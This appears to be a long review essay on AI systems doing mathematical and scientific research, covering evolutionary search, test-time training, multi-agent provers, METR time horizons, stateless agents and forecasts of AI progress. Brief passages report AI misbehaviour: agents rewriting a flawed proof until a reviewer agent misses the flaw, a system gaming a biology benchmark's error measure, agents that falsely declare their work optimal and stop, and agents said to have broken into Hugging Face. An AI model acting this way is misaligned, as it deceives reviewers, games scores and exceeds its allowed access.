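People suggested some of the optimization methods for AlphaEvolve's work on the autocorrelation bound. The results in the last three rows all came from the same open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so they are the fairest to compare. OpenEvolve was still at a disadvantage, because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing.

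Evolutionary search can also get stuck near a solution it already has. Another system, ThetaEvolve, started from AlphaEvolve's function and improved the autocorrelation bound only from 1.50317 to 1.50314, with a function that looked almost the same. TTT-Discover started from random functions and found a different one that improved the bound further.

### Training on the problem itself

Evolutionary search improves the prompts but doesn't change the model. TTT-Discover (Test-Time Training to Discover) also trains the model during the search, on its own attempts at the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model before the next round. A run costs about $500.

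Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its average reward, which is sensible when the model will answer many different questions. In a search for one record-breaking solution, only the best attempt matters. Suppose the record is a score of 1.0. Model A always scores 0.9, while Model B scores 1.1 on 1% of attempts and 0.1 on the rest. Model A has the higher average (0.9 against 0.11) but will never break the record, while Model B has a better than 99% chance of breaking it within 512 attempts.

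TTT-Discover therefore uses a different objective, which *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes in a form equivalent to:

$$J_\beta=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for an attempt, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the attempts the model might make from a given starting solution. When $\beta$ is close to zero, $J_\beta$ is close to the average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the exponential makes the highest rewards dominate, and $J_\beta$ approaches the highest possible reward. With $\beta=30$, the bold model scores about 0.95 and the cautious one 0.90, so training would favor the bold one.

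A large $\beta$ makes training unstable early on, when a few lucky attempts can dominate, but a small $\beta$ stops working later, when each improvement is tiny. The system therefore adjusts $\beta$ during training, separately for each starting solution.

It also has to choose which earlier solutions to build on. It gives each stored solution $s$ a score:

$$Q(s)+c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

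$Q(s)$ is the best reward that any attempt starting from $s$ has achieved, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that rank well. $T$ is the total number of times the system has built on any solution, $n(s)$ is the number of times it has built on $s$ or its descendants, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The system can therefore still choose a mediocre solution that it has rarely built on.

On the autocorrelation problem, the model first wrote programs that made small improvements to a random function, which brought the bound down to about 1.510. It then followed an idea from an earlier paper and switched to linear programming, a standard way to optimize under many constraints, which lowered the bound to about 1.504. Each constraint limits the height of the autoconvolution at one point, and most make no difference because the autoconvolution is far below the limit there. The model made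 its last improvements by concentrating on the points where the autoconvolution almost reaches the limit. The final function, which the model found without human intervention, has 30,000 steps.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported results for every problem they tried, including the failures. TTT-Discover didn't beat the record on a second autocorrelation inequality, and it tied the record for packing circles into a square. It wrote the fastest known program for an operation used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, but didn't beat the best human entry in another contest for fast programs. Its programs would have won two past competitions run by AtCoder, a programming-contest site.

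The team also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. This table gives the running time of the best AlphaFold program each version found on one type of chip, in microseconds, with the same number of attempts each time:

| Version | Running time |
|---|---|
| Best human program | 1,371 |
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Training on average reward, building on earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training, building on earlier solutions | 2,061 |
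| Training, but starting afresh each time | 5,274 |
| No training, starting afresh each time | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the biggest difference, and training hardly helped without it. Training on the average reward also added little. Only the objective that favors the best attempts took the system past the human record. These results come from one task, however, and other settings might have narrowed the gaps.

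The new results are better constructions and faster programs, found by what Boden calls exploration. The TTT-Discover paper generously defines a discovery as any solution that scores above the best known one. Its overlap bound is only 0.013% below the human record, which closes less than 3% of the gap between that record and the best proven lower limit. Still, such gains are hard to get in problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades.

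Training a model on one score makes it more likely to exploit that score. In biology, TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, partly by adding steps that directly optimize the benchmark's measure of error. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed the result, warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight. TTT-Discover also needs graded rewards, so it can't yet learn from a verifier that only accepts or rejects, such as Lean.

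### Dividing the work among agents

Google's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, is meant for research where the question may change along the way. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents built on commercially available Gemini models. A mathematician settles the question and goals with a project coordinator agent. The coordinator then opens a workstream for each goal, run by another agent that can call on specialist agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs.

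The agents share files and send one another messages. A coding agent can't mark its work as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent approves. Each workstream ends in a report, which every reviewer must approve. If a workstream fails, the coordinator keeps the record and tells the mathematician, so that later attempts don't repeat the mistake.

Marc Lackenby, an early user, gave the system an open problem about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing generators and the rules those generators obey. A group of two elements, for example, needs only one generator $a$ and the rule $a^2=1$. Without the rule, all the powers of $a$ are different and the group is infinite. A description of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one of its rules makes the group infinite. The problem is whether every finite group has such a description.

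The system opened one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it, much as OpenAI did in its Navier–Stokes run. In one workstream, a coding agent found two descriptions that failed to be just finite, and the agents worked out how to make more. The coordinator recognized that these examples didn't refute the statement, because the same group may have another description that is just finite. An agent reviewing the report then noticed a method that could prove the statement, and the workstream switched to that method.

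Another round of review found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, found "a really, really clever proof strategy" in it and realized that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof, and he generalized the result. This collaboration depended on the system showing him a failed attempt instead of deleting it.

Another user, Semon Rezchikov, got an elegant proof of a lemma he needed. He also found it useful when the system quickly showed him that an approach led nowhere, because he might have spent a week on it. Other users found the system less helpful.

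With no human help, the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was built on, scored 19%. The agents used more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the work. A stronger model can also make up the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of the same name scored 98% on a later version of the tier.

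The reviewers cause two characteristic failures. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewer no longer notices the flaw. Zheng and colleagues say this is rare but produces the most dangerous wrong proofs, because people also find the error harder to see. Sometimes the agents never agree, and the revisions become increasingly hallucinated, which the team calls a "death spiral". Users have learned to recognize these spirals and trust the output less. A second model as reviewer may catch more errors, but it doesn't replace a proof checker or a specialist.

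### When thousands of attempts are much the same

All these methods depend on the model proposing different things, but models often repeat themselves. In the 2024 study of research proposals, the model produced about 20 versions of each distinct idea on average. That figure depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, and the model is now old. But reinforcement learning can cause entropy collapse, which would make the problem worse.

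For the AlphaFold program, the best version from 25,600 independent attempts took nearly four times as long to run as the human record. With the same number of attempts and no training, a system that built on earlier solutions found a version more than twice as fast as the best independent one. The independent attempts kept repeating the same early work, while the system's attempts could continue from earlier solutions.

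Switching between ideas more often does not always help, though. In HorizonMath, every model that Wang and colleagues compared used longer chains of thought for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Among the open models, the weaker ones changed strategy more often. A search may do better if each attempt follows one approach properly and different attempts take different approaches, as when one group tries to prove a statement and another tries to disprove it.

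Trying a variety of ideas is harder when each test takes a lot of resources. In *JANUS*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe a system for machine learning research that uses a model to predict which experiments are worth running. The model compares proposals in pairs, judging how much each would improve the result, how much the system would learn from it, and what further experiments it would make possible. The system then runs the most promising proposal and uses the outcome to improve later predictions. The researchers report that it achieved better results than other systems.

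Such predictions save money, but they also act as a weak verifier at the start of the search. The model would predict that a surprising idea will fail, so the system might discard it without a test. Giving credit for how informative an experiment would be reduces that risk, provided the model can identify informative experiments.

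## What does it take to keep working and learning for days or weeks?

A search can discard a failed candidate and try another, but a long project also contains chains of steps in which each step relies on the ones before it. If every step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P(n)=p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes them 90% of the time. Its chance of success drops to one half after 69 steps at 99% and after 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement that barely shows on a test of single steps can therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times as long.

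Correcting mistakes also makes an agent more likely to finish a long task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and catches and fixes 90% of its errors before building on them. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the agent's chance of completing 1,000 steps without one rises from about one in 23,000 to 37%. Software tests and the Lean proof checker catch many errors immediately, but a mistaken assumption about what an experiment measures can go unnoticed for weeks because the code still runs.

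A model's errors aren't independent, because one error makes later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and in each turn the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Accuracy fell as the turns went on, and models made more errors when the conversation already contained their own errors. Larger models still had this problem, but letting the model reason before each answer fixed it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

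Those models are old, but newer agents still have trouble with long sessions. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than a reference method that made independent attempts, but fell behind it as the sessions grew longer. Several shorter sessions could therefore achieve more than one long session with the same budget.

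### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task models can complete. To estimate it, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

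where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. If $h$ were 12 hours and $\beta$ were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be only a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A model with an overall success rate of 50% can still be much more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with only some of the tasks it failed.

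*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The trend doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

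The longest horizons are much less certain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and this model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. With so few failures, many different curves fit the results about equally well. This is why METR warns about measurements above 16 hours.

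METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are secondhand and depend on estimates of how long the new tasks would take people.

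### Why a week-long task is not a week of research

METR's original tasks have clear success criteria, and a program can score the results. In research, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Lee points out that in real workplaces, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, they rarely have to economize on a limited resource, and few tasks have severe consequences for a mistake. He also argues that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR says these times are probably too long because the people it hires know the project less well than someone already working on it. If all the times were too long by the same factor,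 correcting them would shorten every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. A bias that grew with task length would also distort the trend.

METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. In one task from the November update, which tested judgement more directly, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the rejected papers in the shadow evaluation, where agents also did well on engineering and badly on judgement.

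In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. He compares benchmark horizons with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The comparison isn't controlled, since the mix of tasks employees gave to agents may have changed over those months, but it is still better evidence about everyday research than an automatically scored benchmark.

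### Working beyond the context window

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much text as a novel. An agent that works for days produces far more than that in code, test results and failed ideas, so developers have to decide which parts stay in the window.

The simplest way to keep an agent working when its context window fills up is to replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, but the summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter. An agent can also write notes in files and consult them later. In one run that Zhang and colleagues examined, an agent used an old note to add a missing feature to a much later program. A third option is for the developer to end the conversation and start a new one from a written record of the project.

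Agents don't always use notes well. In another run, two agents built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. Their work overlapped again on the next feature, even though one of them had posted a note claiming it.

A restart doesn't help either if the agent resumes its old conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of CORAL, a system in which parallel agents choose their own experiments and share notes. The run continued to a billion tokens, but the last improvement came after 231 million. The agents kept declaring their programs optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they didn't use a single tool. Prompts to continue had no effect, and restarts failed because each agent returned to the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

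### Agents that start afresh

Zhang and colleagues built a system that avoids long conversations. An ordinary program, called the harness, stores the candidate solutions and their scores. An agent called the Advisor receives the task, the best solution so far and a summary of recent experiments, then assigns an experiment to each of several Workers. A Worker receives only its assignment, its current candidate and the feedback from its last trial. The harness deletes the Worker's conversation after each trial, and the Advisor also starts afresh each time.

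The summary separates experiments that ran but gave no improvement from those that crashed. A crash doesn't show whether an idea is good, so an agent that confuses the two may abandon a promising approach.

The main test was a programming exercise published by Anthropic, in which the goal is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. Every system used GPT-5.5 in Codex and made three runs of a billion tokens each. Most of these tokens came from text that the agents read repeatedly. The table gives average cycles, so lower is better.

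| System | After 250 million tokens | After 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1,478 | 1,343 |
| CORAL | 1,524 | 1,350 |
| SwarmResearch | 1,502 | 1,276 |
| Stateless agents | 1,149 | 1,112 |

The worst run of the stateless system beat the best of the nine others. The stateless system needed an average of 68 million tokens to match SwarmResearch's final result, which took 986 million.

But short tests can give the wrong ranking. On four large programming projects, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language, the stateless system trailed the best competitor after 175 million tokens and led after 700 million. The effects of removing parts of the method also grew over time. When Workers could read the full record and each other's candidates, the system lost 5 to 11 cycles over 100 million tokens, but 224 over a full run, apparently because the extra information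 distracted the Workers from their assignments.

Removing the Advisor's assignments also reduced progress over the next 100 million tokens, by between 10% and 84% depending on the task and the starting point. The Advisor used at most about half a percent of the tokens.

These results support choosing carefully what each agent reads. They are weaker evidence for deleting conversations, because the team varied what the agents saw but never let them keep their conversations. EvoX also used a fresh agent for each new candidate and did much worse, so fresh agents alone are not enough for good results. Most of the other comparisons used a single run per system, because one run can cost thousands of dollars. Every task had an automatic score, which the harness needs to pick the best candidate. Without one, a person would have to judge which results were worth keeping.

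### Ten weeks on one problem

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through a much longer project. For about ten weeks, it tried to improve an image-recognition network that had to compare channels, each of which responds to a different feature of the whole picture. Most image-recognition networks compare different parts of the picture instead. The researchers chose this design because the agent couldn't simply reuse well-known recipes.

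For each experiment, the agent proposed a change, edited the files, submitted a training job, and recorded its reason and the outcome in a log. It kept the change if accuracy improved and reversed it if not. It tried about 100 ideas, one at a time, using roughly 2,400 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time. The researchers decided when to move to a harder dataset and occasionally revised the instructions, but the agent chose the experiments.

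On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the results went as follows:

| Experiments | Share that helped | Average gain when one helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7 to 13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14 to 42 | 21% | 0.17 points |
| 43 to 67, after the rules changed | 38% | 0.19 points |

The first change, which added a standard component, accounts for about 80% of the total improvement on this dataset. Accuracy rose from 70% to 95.1% by experiment 30, and the next 12 experiments did not improve it. The agent kept proposing changes during this plateau, but most were small adjustments to settings, and it didn't detect that these had stopped working.

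The researchers then gave it access to scientific papers and code repositories, and changed its instructions to allow changes to the network's code. The share of its experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%. Accuracy rose to 96.6%, which removed almost a third of the remaining errors. This can fairly be called a recovery, but it came from ideas working more often, as the average gain was hardly larger than during the plateau.

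We can't tell which change ended the plateau, because the model got the papers, the permission and a new requirement to justify its ideas from the literature at the same time. There was also only one run, with no human researcher working on the same problem for comparison. But the model's abilities didn't change, so what people allowed it to do must have mattered a great deal.

The rule for keeping changes also limited the agent. The agent compared each experiment with a single best design, so it could never develop a second design that started out worse, or test two changes that help only in combination. The search systems that keep several populations of solutions avoid this problem. The stateless system also avoids it by letting each Worker improve its own candidate even when another Worker has a better one.

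Safdar and Saadeldin attribute only part of the agent's caution to the rule. After an ambitious idea failed, the agent proposed safe ones for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Late in the project, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another small variation of the same design. Only two of its last 18 experiments helped. Agents in the shadow evaluation also backed away from their best ideas after one weak test, so this caution may be common.

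### Learning from a reward that comes too late

Developers could try to train such habits away, but the usual form of reinforcement learning works much better on short problems than on long ones. When a model answers an arithmetic question, the reward comes within seconds and covers a few lines of working. An agent may take 12 hours and hundreds of turns to reproduce the results of a research paper, then receive one score. Group Relative Policy Optimization gives every token in that attempt the same advantage. If one bad decision ruined the attempt, training also makes the hundreds of sensible decisions around it less likely.

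Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps in an attempt deserve the reward. With enough attempts, mistakes in assigning credit would average out, because sensible decisions appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But eight attempts at a 12-hour task take 96 hours of running time and yield only eight scores.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem by starting with imitation. They collected thousands of long work records from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained a model with 106 billion parameters to continue them. The records were too long for the context window, so the team cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each piece. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, this raised the model's score from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100. The average attempt also grew from 115 turns to 733, and from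 an hour and a half to almost nine hours.

The team then used reinforcement learning with a time limit that grew in stages. A judge model scored the code against a detailed checklist, so unfinished work could earn part of the reward.

| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training on long records | 38.6 |
| After imitating long records | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
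| 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Each stage also added more training, so these scores don't isolate the benefit of a longer limit. Nearly three quarters of the total improvement came from imitation, and the finished model still scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (69.8). Imitation can teach a model to work steadily for nine hours, but only if another model can already do it. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over only slightly to other work. On a well-known set of 500 software repairs, the model solved 314, up from 304 before that stage.

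In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, to answer difficult questions by searching the web and examining images. They limited it to 25 rounds of tool use for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. A weak model gains little from a high limit because, once an attempt has gone wrong, extra searches mostly prolong it. Even with the gradual increase, collecting the 512 attempts for one training step could alone take 36 minutes.

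For the first five steps, a stronger model also rated each token in the student's imperfect attempts. This directly addresses credit assignment, since the student gets feedback on every token as well as a score at the end. In a separate experiment with ten steps of this guidance, the student did better than one without a teacher, but its results declined as the guidance continued, so the guidance was stopped early in the main run.

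Later, the model's entropy collapsed, meaning its outputs became much less varied, and it stopped improving. Tai and colleagues returned to an earlier version and resumed training with a larger reward for variety and smaller updates. On one benchmark, the final model answered 35.7% of questions correctly with 50 rounds of tool use, compared with 32.3% for the best earlier model of similar size. With 75 rounds, the final model answered 42.3% correctly.

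The evidence for increasing the number of rounds gradually is mixed. A run that allowed 75 rounds from the beginning started about as well as a 25-round run, then got worse. But that run also kept its teacher, and the 25-round run with prolonged guidance got worse too, so the higher limit may not be the cause. The final model made only about 22 tool calls per attempt during training, far short of a research project lasting weeks.

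Zhang and colleagues propose another approach, based on the stateless design. Each Worker's trial is short and ends with its own score, so it could be used as a separate training example. The Advisor could learn in the same way from the outcomes of its assignments. The proposal is untested, and it would undervalue some useful failures. An experiment that fails but reveals why a whole approach is wrong would get a low immediate score, even though it may be the most valuable one of the week.

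### Must the model itself keep learning?

Human researchers usually finish a project better prepared for the next one, but a deployed language model normally doesn't, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed while people use it. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is one of the main obstacles to using models as workers. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play well from those instructions, however good they became.

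Richard Sutton made a more general criticism in an interview with Patel that September, arguing that an intelligent system should learn continually from what happens when it acts, as animals do, without a separate training phase. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel the following month that models have no equivalent of what people do during sleep, when the day's experiences become part of lasting memory. A model's context window works like short-term memory, and its contents are lost when the conversation ends.

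One reply is that notes can substitute for changes to a model's weights. None of Zhang's agents remembered anything from one trial to the next, yet the system kept improving. In a 98-hour run with one Worker, the best program took 1,151 cycles a quarter of the way through and 1,109 at the end. Notes also have advantages over weight changes, since people can read them, correct them and restore an earlier version.

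But that experiment shows progress on one task, which is different from becoming a better researcher. The harness stored a faster program, and an agent starting on another program would have had to relearn what worked. Notes could carry general lessons across tasks if an agent wrote down the right ones, but in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the log recorded a correct result without the conditions under which it held. The agent found that training on blends of two pictures reduced accuracy on the small dataset. It then left blending off for a harder dataset, where blending turned out to help, and it reviewed such settings only after the researchers told it to.

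The researchers did find the log useful. When they briefly dropped its fixed format to save tokens, the agent's decisions got worse. A short summary of the project's findings also made later proposals more coherent. So notes preserve some of what an agent has learned, but it is harder to say whether they can preserve skill. Patel's saxophone students and the laboratories that couldn't build a laser from written descriptions both had trouble learning a skill from notes.

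Longer context windows would let an agent keep more of its original experience and rely less on summaries. But using that experience well would still be a problem, since Zhang's Workers did worse when they could read more.

Frequent retraining is another possible substitute. A developer can collect the results of many projects and train the next version of the model on them, so the lessons end up in the weights. During its Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI switched its agents to a version with further training, so some of this already happens within days. Retraining works best where a verifier can identify the successes. It also requires access to people's work, and the disputes over Buckmaster's drafts and Mestre's dissertation show why researchers may refuse to give it.

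Systems can also update a model's weights while it works on a problem, as TTT-Discover did in 2026. Its training helped mainly when combined with stored solutions, which suggests that weight updates and an external record complement each other. But the training was for a single problem, so it doesn't show that a model can accumulate skill across different projects. Repeatedly updating one model also risks damaging its existing abilities. During ProRL's longer training, the model stopped solving some problems it had solved before.

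A direct test would give an agent a series of related projects and compare its performance on the tenth with its performance on the first. One version of the agent would only keep notes, another would only update its weights after each project, and a third would do both. If the notes-only version improved as much as the others, fixed weights would be much less of an obstacle than Patel, Sutton and Karpathy believe.

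## What did developers and critics predict, and what do they say now?

Andrej Karpathy, who has doubts about how models learn, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away. Nobody can check that forecast until the mid-2030s, but the dates for other predictions have already passed.

### What the developers forecast

In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". He didn't define a novel insight, and Fortune (2025) reported that some readers accused him of shameless hype. In mathematics, the forecast came true in May 2026 with the unit distance proof. Both OpenAI and outside mathematicians called its ideas original. The evidence from other sciences is weaker, because the gluon formula was a modest result and the origin of the ART discovery is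 in dispute.

Altman runs a company that depends on investors' expectations, which is a reason to check his forecasts but doesn't make them wrong. His later claims are harder to check. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, July 2026) reported his view that AI had reached the singularity, which usually means the point where progress outruns human understanding or control. There is no agreed test that would prove this, and an expert replied that a recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, didn't prove it either.

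Noam Brown and Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced their model's Olympiad score in July 2025. Brown wrote that o1 had thought for seconds and the new model thought for hours, with plenty of room to go further. He also thought AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. Wei noted that, over four benchmarks, models had progressed from problems that take top human contestants about a tenth of a minute to problems that take them about 100 minutes.

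Brown's forecast has held up well in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra worked for about 15 hours on each of the Erdős problems it solved in Epoch AI's trial, and the Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours. These are running times, so they can't be added to Wei's series, which measures human effort.

Brown made another prediction in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results that would have cost about $2,000 in tokens at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zvi quotes him in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* as saying that the company had solved no Millennium problem "(yet)", but that it hadn't spent much on each attempt and could use far more test-time compute. Five weeks later, OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof, using tokens worth perhaps $6.5 million. The agents also ran on a newer model, so the result wasn't due to extra computation alone.

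Brown and Wei have the same commercial interest as Altman, but insiders can also be too cautious. In 2021, Wei, then a doctoral student, predicted that the best model would score 30% on a well-known set of competition problems by July 2025. He thought other forecasters were too optimistic, but models passed 90% in 2024.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two targets: an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher, able to complete larger projects on its own, by March 2028. OpenAI met the intern target by its own assessment. The 2028 target is not yet due, and mid-2026 agents fell well short of it in the shadow evaluation. In late November 2026, Pachocki called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Such a cap could delay the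 2028 target.

### Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of November 2026 surprised nearly everyone who had put a date on it. Most of these forecasts come from Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected proof |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz, in an even-odds bet against Daniel Litt | By the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | 2040s |
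| October 2026 | Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" |
| A week before the announcement | Metaculus | 2035 |

The Metaculus dates may lag behind what forecasters thought, because many of them rarely update their entries, but even a generous correction wouldn't bring the estimate to 2026. Claude's forecast was no better. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

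Schwartz won $200. Litt came within six weeks of winning. He had accepted even odds, which almost any mathematician would have considered favorable to him.

In March 2026, Tao told Patel that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas, according to Understanding AI. In October he expected it to take a person working with a new kind of AI and a new kind of mathematics, The New Indian Express reports. His date was wrong by more than two decades, but the reasons he gave for it may still turn out to be partly right, because Alpöge did work with a machine, and their chain of theta lifts may be the sort of new connection Tao had in mind. If so, his mistake was thinking that current models couldn't help find one.

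Some forecasters then overcorrected. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the probability on real-money markets that someone would settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. The Riemann proof is evidence that models can solve famous problems, but P versus NP may need very different methods.

### Mathematicians who changed their minds

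Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who doesn't work for an AI company, has left an unusually complete record of changing his mind. In July 2025, in remarks quoted by Willison (2025), he listed the obstacles that remained between winning a contest medal and doing research: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He allowed that developers might soon solve some of these problems, or already had. Early in 2026, he told Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or medium Olympiad problem. That was a fair description of the early Erdős solutions, but as Alberto points out in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, the unit distance proof had made it obsolete by May.

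His best-known forecast is a March 2025 bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. According to *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), Besiroglu wins if, in March 2030, the best models can write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025. The models must work without detailed mathematical guidance, and computation must cost at most $100,000 per paper. Litt decides who has won.

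Litt gave Besiroglu odds of three to one. In February 2026, before any of the year's major proofs, he wrote in an essay on his site, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, that he had underestimated the pace of progress and now expected to lose the bet.

OpenAI's October release may already contain a result good enough to win the bet. It includes a number theory result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The release's results reportedly needed little computation on average. But OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, so Litt can't yet tell how much guidance the model received. He would also have to judge the manuscript as a paper, and many readers found the release poorly written. The full Riemann proof wouldn't qualify, because Alpöge guided the work and released only code.

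Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, described a similar shift. In late 2025, GPT-5 took about 20 seconds to prove a statement that he thought would have taken him about an hour. He concluded that mathematicians had entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI sped up their research but still needed them. He didn't estimate how long it would last. For the problems that Alpöge and OpenAI chose in 2026, people were still useful mainly for making that choice, giving early direction and later working out what the proof meant.

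Scott Aaronson, who spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his papers. He thought it almost certainly couldn't write a whole good research paper, but wondered how long that would remain true. Fourteen months later, an AI system had proved a conjecture that carries his name. After Anthropic then announced its proof of Valiant's conjecture, Aaronson blogged about it over a glass of wine. "I don't even like alcohol much," he wrote. "These days, though, can you blame me?" (quoted in Herbst, 2026, *167 Years, Then a Week*).

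In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. His plan implied a forecast of sorts, since he aimed only to reduce the proof to results known by the 1980s in that time. Anthropic's agents formalized the whole proof two years into the project. A worry he expressed in December 2024 has held up much better. He wrote that mathematicians want a system that proves a theorem correctly and explains the proof in a way people understand, and he worried that language models would fail at correctness and theorem provers at explanation. Combining language models with theorem provers has largely solved the problem of correctness but not the problem of explanation.

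### What critics concede and maintain

Dario Amodei forecast that AI could compress a century of biology into a decade or less. In March 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, replied that he expected current methods to produce "yes-men on servers" instead. He argued that models resemble excellent students, who often make mediocre researchers, and he counted himself among them. School, he said, rewards people for answering questions that already have answers, while a scientist like Einstein asks questions nobody has thought of or says that everyone is wrong. Hugging Face hosts and promotes openly available models, so it competes in some ways with Anthropic and OpenAI.

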